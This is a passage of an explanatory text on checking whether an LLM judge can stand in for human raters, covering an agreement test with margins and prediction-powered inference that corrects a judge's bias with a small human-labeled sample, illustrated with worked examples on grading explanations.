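Suppose the judge is at least as close as Cara on 72 of 100 explanations, and Cara is at least as close as the judge on 74, with the 46 ties counting for both. The judge is slightly worse but much cheaper, so the test includes a margin in its favor. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for comparisons with experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats Cara with a margin of 0.2 (p = .008) but not with 0.1 (p = .14). To pass, it must beat at least half of the people after a correction for multiple tests.

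On nine of ten tasks, at least one of the six models passed with some prompt. Results also varied within tasks. When rating skin lesion images, the models passed on features involving color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to cases where different people labeled different items, and finds that models pass in about half the setups.

Passing Calderon and colleagues' test shows only that an automated judge agrees with human raters. They prove that the ideal judge under this test gives the majority label or the average rating, even when the raters are wrong. The test is more informative when the human labels are trustworthy, such as a mathematician's verdict on whether an explanation contains an error.

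Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an average, such as the share of explanations that are free of errors. It uses a small human-labeled sample to correct the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version:

Estimate = judge's average on the unlabeled items − average of (judge's label − human label) on the labeled items

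Suppose a mathematician checks 200 explanations and passes 65% of them, while the judge passes 78% of the same 200. The judge is therefore 13 points too lenient. If it passes 80% of another 2,000 unchecked explanations, the mathematician would pass an estimated 80 − 13 = 67% of them. If the judge and the mathematician disagree on 30 of the 200, the margin of error is about 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the mathematician's labels alone. Without the judge, the mathematician would have to label about 305 explanations to reach a margin of 5.4 points.

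This version can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a weight that reduces the judge's influence. With the best weight and a very large unlabeled set, the judge saves a share of the human labels equal to about r², where r is the correlation between its labels and the human ones. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of people's choices in 39,716 comparisons of chatbot answers. If people chose each option about half the time, r is 0.37, and the judge would save only about 13% of the human labels.

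The standard method also requires the labeled items to be a random sample. If people check only the explanations that were difficult for the judge, the correction will be misleading. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of the method that ranks models when earlier results influence which comparisons people see next.

The method corrects the judge toward whatever the human labels measure. If the labels are ratings, the result is a more precise estimate of approval. If they are readers' decisions to accept or reject answers, the developer can estimate separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers and calculate d′ from them. The judge would probably reduce the number of labels needed only slightly, because one person's decision is hard to predict. A judge whose predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with readers' decisions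 would reduce it by about 9%.
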